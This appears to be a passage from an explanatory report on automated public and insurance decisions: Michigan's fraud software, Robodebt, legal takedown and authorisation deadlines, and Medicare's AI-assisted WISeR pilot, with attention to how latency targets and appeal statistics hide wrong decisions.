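People often quote a higher figure, 93%, from an earlier review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). Neither percentage is the share of claimants who owed nothing. According to the State of Michigan, most people whose findings it reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, the claimant had not earned the wages during the weeks in question.

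The investigators' lower reversal rate is weak evidence that human involvement helped, because the agency didn't assign cases to investigators at random. It is also unclear how much the software did alone. The table implies that the software decided 64% of the reviewed cases, while the court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of findings potentially resulted from "auto-adjudication". The parties to the lawsuit used that word inconsistently, which may explain part of the gap.

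The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after the system started and four months after claimants sued. It finished its own review two years later and began to refund more than $20.8 million.

Compensation took much longer. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), a state court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement on 29 January 2024, with payments due by the end of March. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* explains that few people shared the money because the Michigan Supreme Court had limited the case in 2019 to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 eligible people, of whom 3,206 filed claims.

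A separate federal lawsuit achieved less. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled for the two agency supervisors who had appealed, because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

### Robodebt

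Australia's Robodebt scheme, whose performance targets discouraged officials from checking debt notices, made a similar assumption about income. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, and correctly claim benefits for the second half. Averaging would show an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the student would seem to have hidden A$13,000. The method works for people with steady earnings throughout the year. But many people claim benefits for part of a year because their earnings have stopped, so the method was least reliable for the people the government used it on.

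Catherine Holmes, who led the official inquiry, called income averaging "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence, in a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The New Daily (2023) reports that more than A$750 million was wrongly recovered from 381,000 people. The trade publication Mortgage Business gives a larger total of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, which includes money the government demanded but didn't collect.

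These totals do not provide an error rate comparable to Michigan's. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. All of those debts lacked a lawful basis, but cancelling them together did not establish how many people had in fact been overpaid.

Averaging continued from July 2015 to November 2019, even though people had noticed the fault. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that numerous decisions by an appeals tribunal rejected averaging while the scheme was running. Each ruling could help the person who had appealed, but the government kept sending notices to others until the year the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful.

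A class action settled in 2020 for A$1.2 billion. After the inquiry reported in 2023, a separate investigation found that two former department heads and ten other public servants had breached the code of conduct, as SBS reported.

### Is a uniform error easier to repair?

Defenders of automated decisions can reply that a consistent mistake at least has a cause that someone can find. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of a shooting range where every shot lands in the same wrong place. An observer can predict where the next shot will land and look for an explanation, such as a bent sight on the team's shared rifle. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when the results depend on a single algorithm.

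In the worked example, once the agency discovers that the software fails on irregular incomes, it can send those 1,000 cases to caseworkers and let the software decide the rest. The caseworkers would make 100 mistakes and the software none, compared with the 600 or 1,000 that either makes alone. To find the caseworkers' scattered mistakes, the agency would have to check all 10,000 cases again.

Michigan's experience partly supports the reply. The agency's examiners overturned every fraud finding that rested on a claimant's failure to answer, because the same faulty rule had produced them all. But the other findings needed individual review. Similarly, the federal court refused to treat the claimants as one group because they had encountered different faults at different stages, with different consequences. Software with many rules can produce varied errors even when it applies each rule uniformly.

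An organisation will also miss a uniform error if it checks the wrong records. An auditor can't tell from quarterly wages that the software has spread them over the wrong weeks, and would need payslips or another independent record of when the person worked. A lender has a harder task, because it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

Complaints are a poor substitute for such an audit. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the roughly 67,700 fraud cases in Michigan, or about 7%. Yet the agency reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. An organisation that treated the lack of an appeal as agreement would have concluded that the system worked well.

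Auditors could have detected the problem in the first month by checking ten findings chosen at random. Under the standard of the later review, the chance of finding at least three wrong ones would have been above 99%. Late detection does more harm when a system is fast, and this one produced an average of about 2,000 findings a month that the agency later reversed.

Errors that affect small groups are much harder to find. Suppose the software makes the wrong decision for only ten people in 10,000, all with the same rare combination of circumstances. A random sample of 300 cases would miss all ten 74% of the time, and the agency would need to check about 2,600 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one. It could check unusual cases more often, but only if it knew which features to look for. Creel and Hellman note that one method of auditing for fairness leaves out groups below a chosen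 size, so a system can pass the audit even if it makes errors about the same few people every time.

Detecting an error also has to lead to a change in the rule. In Australia, the tribunal decisions contained the information the government needed, but nobody with the power to stop the scheme acted on them in time. Monitoring would have required someone to compare appeals the government lost for the same reason, and the government to commit to suspending the rule once they reached a set number. Without that commitment, an organisation that benefits from the error, for example by collecting debts, has a reason to settle individual complaints and keep the rule.

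Decisions returned to staff still need monitoring. After Michigan switched off automatic fraud findings, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions on appeal in the year to September 2016. Appealed cases are more doubtful than most, and hearings often bring out new facts, so that figure isn't the agency's overall error rate. But it leaves little reason to assume the staff's decisions were reliable.

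### When do people prefer an algorithm?

Many people evidently think a machine would be more consistent than a person but still want a person to decide. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 US adults in December 2022 for *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023). In that survey, 47% thought AI would be better than people at evaluating all job applicants in the same way, and 15% thought it would be worse. Yet 71% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, and 7% were in favour.

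Experiments show that people's preference for the machine changes with the task and with what they have seen. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people relied more on advice about numerical estimates when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster than those who had not, even if they had seen it perform better.

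The participants in these experiments were making estimates and forecasts, but someone waiting for a decision about their own income has reasons to want a person to decide that have little to do with average accuracy. For example, they may want to explain why they earned all of a year's income in the first six months.

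## How are latency targets set?

A latency target limits how much time someone has to listen to a claimant explain an unusual income. Targets range from milliseconds for a card payment to days for medical treatment. Each is normally based on how fast harm develops, how long customers will wait, a law, or a contract, and only the first requires anyone to consider how many decisions will be wrong.

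### Where the number comes from

**Harm.** An organisation can work out how long a review may take before waiting costs more than acting first. Rearranging the comparison for a single case gives

longest worthwhile wait = [(p − e)(K + hT) − c] / [(1 − p)d].

The numerator is the harm that the review prevents, minus the cost of the review. The denominator is the expected harm per hour of waiting. For the two invented cases, this gives the limits of six minutes and roughly six weeks mentioned earlier. If the benefit agency's caseworkers let wrong cut-offs through in 2% of all cases instead of 5%, the agency's limit would rise to about ten weeks, because a better review is worth a longer wait. The agency can't calculate the limit without estimating how often the system and the reviewers are wrong. In practice, people may know only how fast the harm develops and set the target from that alone.

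Some companies set latency targets by how long customers will wait or how fast competitors respond. An online shop can add a short delay for some customers at random and count how many abandon their purchase. This gives good evidence about lost sales, but doesn't show whether the shop's fraud check made the right decision. A competitor's speed is even weaker evidence. If a lender promises an answer within a minute because its rival does, it still hasn't learned how many one-minute answers are wrong.

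When legislators set a time limit, they usually have evidence that delay does harm, but they rarely have evidence for choosing one limit over another, such as one hour rather than two. The three laws compared below differ in how much they do about errors.

A bank that buys fraud scores from another company usually agrees a maximum response time in the contract, often with a lower price if the supplier misses it. The limit depends on how fast the supplier responds in tests and how long the bank can wait. A penalty for slow responses is much easier to write than one for errors, because both sides can check response times in the same day's records, while errors may not come to light until chargebacks arrive weeks later.

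Latency targets are often derived from other targets. A bank with ten seconds to complete a payment may give its supplier a tenth of a second to return a score. The engineer who receives that limit may not know what harm it was meant to prevent, or whether a slower, more accurate check would still fit within the ten seconds.

### Medians and percentiles

Engineers usually state a latency target as a percentile. A median of 50 milliseconds means half of all decisions take no longer than that, and a 99th percentile of 200 milliseconds means 99% take no longer than 200. At a million decisions a day, the second target allows 10,000 to take longer than 200 milliseconds, and it doesn't limit how much longer.

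Suppose that a system makes a million decisions a day, and that 98% take 50 milliseconds and the other 2% take five seconds. The median is 50 milliseconds, the average is 149, and the 99th percentile is five seconds. Only the 99th percentile reflects how long the 20,000 slow cases take each day, which is a hundred times as long as the rest.

Slow cases become more common as a system consults more records. If it requests five records at once, and each has an independent 1% chance of arriving late, about 5% of decisions wait for at least one late record. With 20 records, the figure is 18%. Removing checks is therefore an effective way to meet a 99th-percentile target, even if each check is fast on average.

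Engineers can also use a smaller model, which needs less computing time but may be less accurate. The added speed can be worth the lost accuracy when the situation changes quickly, as in Lin and Wang's test. Or they can use a small model for the clear cases and send only the rest to a larger one.

Some ways to speed up a decision involve little or no loss of accuracy. A bank can buy more computers, or summarise an account's history before the next payment arrives, although a summary prepared last night will omit this morning's payments. These options require money or engineering time, so a team under pressure to meet a latency target may drop a check instead.

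The remaining method is a cut-off time. The system waits for a record or a score until the limit, then continues without it.

### When no decision is ready

If the missing part is essential, the system can't judge the case before time runs out. It then applies a default on timeout, an outcome chosen in advance for every such case. It might approve the payment, block it, apply a simpler rule, or send the case to a person.

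If a system makes a million decisions a day, one per person, and 0.5% of them time out, 5,000 people a day receive the default without any judgment on their case. The daily results below use the fraud and error rates from the earlier card-payment example and assume that timeouts happen at random.

| | Legitimate payments blocked | Fraudulent payments let through |
|---|---|---|
| No timeouts | 19,800 | 1,000 |
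| 0.5% time out, default is to approve | 19,701 | 1,045 |
| 0.5% time out, default is to block | 24,651 | 995 |

If one payment in 200 times out, blocking those payments by default raises the number of wrong blocks by almost a quarter, because nearly all of them are legitimate. For every 5,000 payments that time out, approving them instead lets through 50 more frauds but stops 4,950 fewer honest customers. Approval is therefore the better default unless a missed fraud does more than 99 times as much harm as a wrong block.

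Sending the 5,000 cases to people would avoid both defaults, but at ten minutes each, they would take 833 hours a day, or more than 100 full-time reviewers.

Timeouts are unlikely to be random. A payment may be slow to check because the customer has a long history or has records in another country, so the same customers could repeatedly receive the default decision. If the default is approval, a fraudster can also get payments through by slowing the check down.

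When a system runs out of time and issues a default outcome, that outcome counts as delivered on time. An organisation whose system cuts off all cases at 200 milliseconds can truthfully report that it met its target in every case, so it has to count timeouts separately to know how many people it didn't assess.

### Three legal deadlines compared

Laws also set time limits, and their texts determine what happens to a case when the time runs out.

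| | Terrorist content, EU | Intimate images, US | Prior authorisation, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | One hour | 48 hours | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise seven days |
| The clock starts when | a platform receives an official removal order | a platform receives a valid request from the person shown | the insurer or public programme receives the request |
| Who judges the case | A public authority, before the clock starts | The platform, before the limit | The insurer or programme, before the limit |
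| Reason for the limit | The content spreads quickly | The Act gives none for the number | Patients wait too long for treatment |
| If the limit passes | The post stays up and the platform risks a penalty | The image stays up and the platform risks a penalty | The patient still has no approval |
| Error the rule encourages | Removing lawful posts | Removing lawful images | Refusing necessary treatment |

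The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) gives services that store users' posts and show them to the public one hour to take down terrorist content. It justifies the limit by the speed at which such content spreads. The European Commission first recommended the limit in March 2018, reasoning that terrorist content does most harm in its first hours online, according to SCL's *EU Commission Recommendation on Operational Measures to Tackle Illegal Content Online*. Telecompaper's *European Commission calls for 1-hour takedown of terrorist content online* (2018) reports that Germany had recently set a 24-hour limit by law and that the UK government wanted a two-hour limit.

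The Commission proposed a binding law later that year. According to eucrim's *Commission Wants Binding EU Rules to Fight Terrorist Content Online*, the evidence of need included almost 700 pieces of official Islamic State propaganda in January 2018 alone and more than 60,000 items that the EU's police agency had flagged since 2015. These figures measure the amount of material, not how much more harm a one-hour limit prevents than a two-hour one.

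The one-hour target also came to apply to a different task. The European Commission's *Preventing Terrorist Content Online* (2018) describes the original recommendation as one hour to respond to a referral, which is a tip from the authorities about a post that the platform then checks against its own rules. Under the regulation, the hour applies to a removal order. A public authority has already assessed the post, and it must explain why the post counts as terrorist content and give the post's exact address. The platform therefore has an hour to carry out a decision, which is far easier than making one, and the regulation doesn't limit how long the authority may take to decide.

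The deadline is suspended if the platform can't comply for technical reasons beyond its control, or if the order contains obvious errors or too little information to carry out. A platform that disagrees with the authority's judgment must still remove the post in time and challenge the order afterwards. If the order came from another EU country, the platform or the post's author has 48 hours to ask the authority in the platform's home country to examine it, and that authority has 72 hours to answer. The platform must also keep the removed material for six months, so it can restore a lawful post.

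EU countries set the penalties. A company that systematically or persistently misses the one-hour deadline can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The regulation also lets countries penalize a platform that fails to restore a post when it should, but it sets no comparable maximum for that.

A platform gains little by refusing a doubtful order, but it may have a stronger incentive to remove borderline posts before any order arrives. An authority can classify a platform that has received two final orders within a year as exposed to terrorist content, and the platform must then take further measures against such content. Removing borderline posts early reduces the chance of receiving those orders. To limit such removals, the regulation requires human oversight and verification when platforms use technical tools for those measures.

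The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* covers sexual images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic fakes. A platform has to remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Act doesn't give a reason for the 48-hour limit. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, and the Congressional Record (2025) prints no debate alongside the bill's passage.

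A picture rarely shows whether the person in it agreed to its publication. A removal request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, contact details, and a short statement of a good-faith belief that the person did not consent. Mondaq's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* explains that lawyers can read the word "valid" in two ways. On one reading, the clock starts once a request contains these items, whether or not the platform has checked the claim, and the platform has 48 hours to carry out the request. On the other, a complete form is not enough, and the platform could have to investigate consent before the time runs out.

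The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced the limit since 19 May 2026. A platform that misses it risks a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The Act protects a platform from liability for removing a lawful image in good faith, but only if the platform acted on facts that made unlawful publication apparent. The Act sets no penalty for a wrong removal and gives the person who posted the image no appeal.

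Many American health plans require prior authorisation, which means they pay for certain treatments only if they approve them in advance. A rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2024), the federal agency that runs the main public health programmes, requires some plans to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and all other requests within seven calendar days. These limits apply to private plans that provide Medicare and to programmes for people on low incomes, among others, but not to plans sold on the federal insurance exchanges. They mostly took effect in 2026.

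Xavier Becerra, the health secretary at the time, said that "too many Americans are left in limbo" while they wait for approval (BenefitsPRO, 2024). This is a reason to shorten the wait, but it doesn't explain the choice of seven days, which is half of the 14 days that many of these plans had before. According to the law firm Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*, a plan can still get an extension to 14 days in total, and the 72-hour limit already applied to many plans. A plan must decide sooner than either limit if the patient's condition requires it.

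When a private Medicare plan misses its deadline, federal regulations treat the request as denied, and the patient can appeal. This legal default leaves the patient to bear the effects of the delay. A plan that is short of time can also meet the deadline by refusing a doubtful request. Refusing saves the plan money at least until an appeal, whereas a wrong approval costs it the price of the treatment.

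The rule provides some counterweight by requiring plans to give a specific reason for each denial. Plans must also publish their average decision time and the shares of requests they approve, deny, and approve after appeal, according to *New CMS Interoperability & Prior Auth Final Rule Effective in 2026*. A high share of approvals after appeal would suggest that the first decisions were poor, but a low share would prove little because many patients never appeal.

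### Delay as a harm

Defenders of deadlines argue that a patient who hears nothing may have no decision to contest, whereas one who receives a refusal can read the reason and appeal. The Medicare rule that treats a late decision as a denial at least gives the patient something to appeal. Similarly, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells people to report a platform once 48 hours have passed since their request. Without that limit, a platform could keep promising to look into the request.

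Deadlines also matter because delay often benefits the organisation that causes it. An insurer keeps its money until it approves a treatment, and a platform saves money by employing fewer people to handle complaints. A penalty for lateness gives an organisation with a growing backlog a reason to hire more reviewers. Under the EU regulation, platforms exposed to terrorist content should have a contact point that authorities can reach at any hour.

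Some harm from delay is permanent. Other people can copy an intimate image while the platform considers a removal request, and taking down the original won't remove the copies. If the platform takes down an image that turns out to be lawful, it can usually restore it.

### The price of punishing only lateness

Critics reply that an organisation will make whichever mistake costs it less. Suppose that removing a lawful image costs a platform $50 in lost business, and that leaving an unlawful one up always leads to the full penalty. If x is the chance that the image is unlawful, the platform saves money by removing it whenever

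x × $53,088 > (1 − x) × $50.

The platform would therefore remove any image with more than about a 0.1% chance of being unlawful, even if 998 out of every 1,000 similar requests were mistaken or malicious. The calculation exaggerates the pressure to remove images, because the FTC won't penalise every missed image and the Act requires only reasonable compliance. But if only one miss in 100 led to a penalty, the platform would still remove anything with more than about a 9% chance of being unlawful.

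Techdirt's *EU Commission Says Social Media Companies Must Take Down 'Terrorist Content'* makes a related objection to the one-hour rule, arguing that whenever companies respond faster, governments demand still faster responses, until companies censor posts before they appear. The prediction that limits would keep shrinking is speculative, and the limit was still one hour in the 2021 regulation. The point about incentives is stronger, since the regulation itself calls for countries to make sure that penalties don't encourage platforms to remove material that isn't terrorist content.

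It's hard to judge their success from the figures the regulation requires. Countries must report how many items platforms removed, how quickly, and how many complaints and court cases followed. They don't have to check a random sample of removals, so removing a lawful post looks like a success if its author never complains.

The objection is therefore strongest against the US image law, which has a short limit, a penalty for lateness and no procedure for correcting a wrong removal. Congress could keep the 48-hour limit, since extending it would leave genuine victims exposed for longer, and add a second limit for restoring lawful images after a complaint, with a penalty for missing it. Wrong removals would then no longer last indefinitely, and platforms would have a reason to look at an image before removing it.

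## Which errors does a latency target hide?

A platform can meet a 48-hour latency target while removing lawful images. Compliance figures can also leave out most of a wait. If a patient needs three requests to get one treatment approved, the insurer may record three prompt answers. Medicare's WISeR pilot, which began in January 2026, has a time limit, software that approves treatments, clinicians who review refusals, and private companies that earn money when they refuse. A lawsuit has made many of the pilot's internal records public, and they show in some detail how errors go uncounted.

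### How WISeR works

Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance plan mainly for people over 65, has rarely required prior authorisation. WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) introduces it in six states for 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. In each state, one technology company (the vendor) evaluates the requests with the help of AI.

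CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives a vendor 72 hours to answer a request submitted through its online portal. Software may approve a request by itself, and CMS wants it to do so wherever possible, but a clinician must review every refusal. A doctor can also treat the patient without submitting a request. The vendor then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it, and the clinic may not be paid.

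Vendors earn a share of the spending their refusals prevent. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the payment for a refused request starts from the average amount Medicare spends on that treatment in the region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate, and an adjustment for the vendor's accuracy and speed. The vendor earns nothing for a refusal if a resubmission or an appeal overturns it.

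The pilot has a serious purpose. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) calculates that Medicare spending on the targeted treatments rose from $2.4 billion in 2019 to $12.3 billion in 2024. Skin substitutes made up 83% of the 2024 total, and federal investigators have warned of fraud in that market. Most of the growth came from higher prices, which prior authorisation does not directly affect, but CMS also wants to spare patients the pain, bleeding and infections that unnecessary procedures can cause.

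Much of the public evidence on how WISeR works in practice comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS in March to obtain records about the pilot (EFF, 2026). *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presents about 1,000 pages that EFF published in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) adds more than 800 pages from October. The documents come from CMS, but EFF chose which of them to highlight.

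### Where the clock starts and stops

The 72-hour limit applies only to the vendor. A clinic may instead send its request through the regional contractor that processes Medicare's bills, and CMS warns that the contractor may need extra time to forward the request and return the answer. If the contractor took two days each way and the vendor took three, the clinic would wait seven days even though the vendor met the limit.

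A latency measurement can also end before anyone can use the decision. A clinic receives a tracking number for its request and submits that number with its bill. In June 2026, 31 members of Congress wrote to CMS about this tracking number (Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene, 2026). CMS had told them that vendors took from less than a day to about three days to decide. The legislators objected that this measurement seemed to end when the vendor decided, although the doctor could not proceed until the tracking number arrived.

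According to CMS, the number comes with the decision, which would leave no gap between them. But in feedback that EFF published, one clinic reported waiting more than six weeks for a number. It is unclear from the complaint whether the decision was late or only the number. The legislators therefore asked for both intervals separately, as well as the total.

Resubmissions hide more of the wait, because the vendor gets a new three-day period each time. The dates below are invented.

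| Day | What happens | Vendor's clock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The clinic asks for approval | Starts |
| 3 | The vendor refuses | Stops at three days |
| 8 | The clinic resubmits with a missing scan report | Starts again |
| 11 | The vendor refuses again | Stops at three days |
| 15 | The clinic resubmits with a longer treatment history | Starts again |
| 18 | The vendor approves | Stops at three days |
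| 20 | The clinic receives the tracking number | Not running |

The vendor can report three decisions, all on time and averaging three days, even though the patient waited 20 days. Extra rounds also improve the vendor's on-time rate. If it had answered one other request late, that rate would have been 50% after this patient's first round and 75% after the third.

A doctor who resubmits can ask to discuss the case with a clinician, and CMS says that the usual time limits apply. But the legislators' letter describes waits of up to 90 minutes on the phone just to schedule the conversation, which then took place a week or more later.

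CMS argues that its payment rules discourage needless rounds of resubmission. Vendors bear the cost of processing each round and can earn only one payment per patient for a given treatment, so a vendor that expects the clinic to persist has a reason to decide correctly the first time. The incentive is weaker if the vendor expects the clinic to give up, because the vendor then keeps the payment and has no more resubmissions to process.

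Vendors can also dismiss a request. The legislators listed dismissal separately from approval and refusal, and asked how often it happened and why. A vendor that dismisses a request on the second day because a form is incomplete may have closed the case on time without judging whether the patient needs the treatment.

### Slow cases behind a good average

CMS's range of less than a day to about three days is hard to reconcile with its own records. According to EFF, internal reports from the first months show that vendors missed the 72-hour limit for a significant number of requests. In one report, a request had gone unanswered for 83 days.

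A single wait of that length barely affects an average. Suppose a vendor receives 1,000 requests in a month, answers 950 after one day and 49 after six days, and leaves one open. The average for the answered requests is about 1.25 days, which excludes the open request because it has no finishing time. If the vendor finally answers it on day 83, the average rises to 1.33 days.

The vendor could also accurately report that it answered 95% of requests on time, but that figure doesn't show how late the others were or who sent them. If all 50 late requests were among the 100 that clinics sent by fax, half of the faxed requests were late, while every other clinic got an answer within a day.

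Averages hide differences in decisions as well as in waiting times. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, refused 12% of all requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in June 2024, but the rates for individual insurers ranged from 0.4% to 23%, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term care. Refusal rates also differ by type of care. AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* states that CVS Health refused 80% of requests for long-term acute care, which an overall refusal rate would not show.

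WISeR's vendors differ too. In Washington State, one vendor approved only 47% of the requests it decided up to 30 March, according to *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. That doesn't prove the vendor was stricter than the others, because the mix of treatments differs between states and some states leave skin substitutes out of the pilot.

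### Approvals nobody checks

About a month before WISeR launched, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and was not fully tested. In the records that EFF describes, the company said it would approve every Ohio request automatically until the software was ready, a default outcome like those that payment systems use after a timeout. It called this "the only path available" because CMS would not postpone the start.

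A system that instantly approved every request would meet any latency target and never wrongly refuse a treatment. It would also approve every request that Medicare's rules exclude, and no one could tell from its response times that it had assessed nobody. For most patients, approval by default would still be better than leaving requests unanswered. In practice, Ohio's clinics complained in March of long response times, and one reported that three patients had cried at the bedside because they had heard nothing about a procedure for spinal fractures.

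Even with finished software, nobody has to review an approval. The clinician's review can turn a refusal into an approval, but not the reverse. This design is defensible because a wrong refusal can leave someone in pain, but it lets wrong approvals go unnoticed. The clinic has been paid and the patient has the treatment, so neither is likely to report a mistake.

The figures from Texas have the same gap. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that about 62% of requests there received initial approval, and that the rate rose to 84% after a physician reviewed the rest. Approval rates in Medicare Advantage often exceed 90%. The article cautions that the Texas figures cover one state and a short period. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* attributes the 62% figure to estimates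 by federal and company officials. It also reports that the Texas vendor, Cohere Health, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care.

Out of 100 requests, 38 were not approved at first, and 22 of those (58%) were approved after review. The effect on patients depends on when the review took place. If Cohere's clinicians looked at the requests before anyone received an answer, the review prevented 22 refusals but caused some delay. If the clinics received refusals and had to try again, 22 patients in 100 faced a refusal that was later reversed. Either way, the figures don't show how many of the 62 initial approvals or the 16 final refusals were wrong.

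### Refusals nobody appeals

A wrong refusal is usually counted as an error only if someone contests it, as in the Cigna and Michigan cases. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses treatment to 100 patients, and ten of them appeal and win. The insurer's records will show ten mistakes, and the other 90 refusals will look correct.

People who cite appeal results often omit that these cover only the refusals that people appealed. In their letter on WISeR, the legislators claim that Medicare Advantage plans overturned 75% of denied requests for prior authorisation on appeal, and 95% of those for post-acute care, which patients receive after a hospital stay. Both percentages come from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) and exclude refusals that nobody appealed, but a reader could easily conclude that at least three quarters of all refusals were mistakes.

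The 75% overturn rate comes from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018), which used data from 2014 to 2016. The Center for Medicare Advocacy, which represents patients, quotes the same report's finding that patients and providers appealed only 1% of denials. They therefore appealed about 100 of every 10,000 denials, and the plans overturned about 75 of those, or 0.75% of all denials. The letter also applies the 75% to prior authorisation alone, although the rate includes refusals to pay bills. Mondaq breaks the 75% down into 70% full and 5% partial reversals.

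A small rate can still represent many people. In those years, the plans overturned about 216,000 denials annually, according to HHS OIG.

The 95% comes from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which concerns admission to skilled nursing facilities. PALTmed's summary reports that 19 insurers, which covered about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, refused 12% of requests, and that patients or providers appealed 18% of those refusals. The table applies these rates to 10,000 requests.

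| | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 |
| Refused | 1,200 |
| Refused, then appealed | 216 |
| Refused, then overturned on appeal | 205 |
| Refused and never appealed | 984 |

The same 205 reversals make up 95% of appealed refusals, 17% of all refusals and 2% of all requests. If we assume that every reversal corrected a mistake and every refusal upheld on appeal was right, the true share of wrong refusals could range from 17%, if none of the 984 unappealed refusals was wrong, to 99%, if all of them were.

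The 95% figure does not hold for all post-acute care either. HHS OIG found in a companion report that the insurers overturned only 36% of refusals for long-term care hospitals on appeal. For inpatient rehabilitation, some overturn rates ranged from 14% to 86%, according to the American Hospital Association.

Patients with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, which would make the unappealed denials more accurate than the appealed ones. But elderly people leaving hospital may be too ill to appeal, however strong their case. HHS OIG cautiously concluded that the overturn rate "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed", as quoted by the AMA, a doctors' association.

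A reversal doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong when the insurer made it, since the appeal may have supplied a missing document. KFF suggests another explanation. If the insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might find it cheaper to give in to all of them. If so, the 95% partly reflects insurers' desire to avoid outside review and a lower rating. Still, a plan that refuses first and gives in to anyone who appeals has given little evidence that its refusals are sound.

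Insurers object that the data are old and incomplete. In MedCity News (2026), the Better Medicare Alliance, which promotes Medicare Advantage, points out that the figures date from 2024 and that plans have since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorisations. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says the reports ignore wide variation in the cost and quality of post-acute care. Both points may be right, but neither shows how many of the remaining refusals are wrong.

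### Treatments nobody received

Suppose two patients ask for an injection for back pain, and the vendor approves one and refuses the other. The doctor can see whether the injection helps the first patient, but nobody finds out whether it would have helped the second. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which cases have a known outcome. The bail studies had the same problem with jailed defendants.

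The gap can be large even if the organisation records everything it sees. Suppose a vendor approves 800 of 1,000 requests and 80 of those treatments prove useless. Its error rate for approvals is 10%. Anywhere from none to all of the 200 patients it refused could have benefited, so its overall error rate is between 8% and 28%, and more data of the same kind won't narrow that range.

The first independent study of WISeR had the same limitation. Health researchers Neprash and Barnett compared the change in treatments in the six states with the change in the rest of the country. In the pilot's first six months, visits for spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the baseline, and visits for other targeted treatments fell by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell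 "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary".

The requirement probably caused the fall. Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports no real drop in treatments that CMS had planned to include but then left out. The gap for injections shrank from roughly 21% in the first three months to 9% in the next three, perhaps because some patients received postponed injections in the spring or because clinics learned how to get requests approved.

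Refusals may not account for the whole decline. A doctor who expects trouble may never send a request, so no clock starts and no refusal appears in the vendor's figures. A patient can drop out partway through. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had received an injection every few months for several years. Under WISeR, he spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one. His clinic then asked him to come back to fill out a form about how he felt, and he didn't go.

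Medicare's savings also don't distinguish correct refusals from wrong ones. Spending falls by the same amount whether the refused injection was useless or would have let someone walk without pain, and vendors receive a percentage of the average price either way, unless someone gets the refusal overturned.

### What a wrong refusal costs the vendor

CMS relies partly on quality scores to keep vendors from refusing too often. The scores reflect accuracy and punctuality, and a low score reduces the vendor's payments, but only by 5% to 10% according to the guide that EFF obtained. Courthouse News reported that EFF has also said vendors can receive up to 20% of the savings.

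A 10% reduction could be a weak penalty. If a vendor correctly refuses 100 requests for treatments of equal price and has a good score, it earns 100 units. If it adds 12 wrong refusals that nobody overturns, and its score falls to the lowest level, it earns 112 × 0.9, or 100.8 units. With a 5% reduction, six wrong refusals would be enough to make up for the penalty. In either case, each additional wrong refusal that stands would increase the vendor's earnings further.

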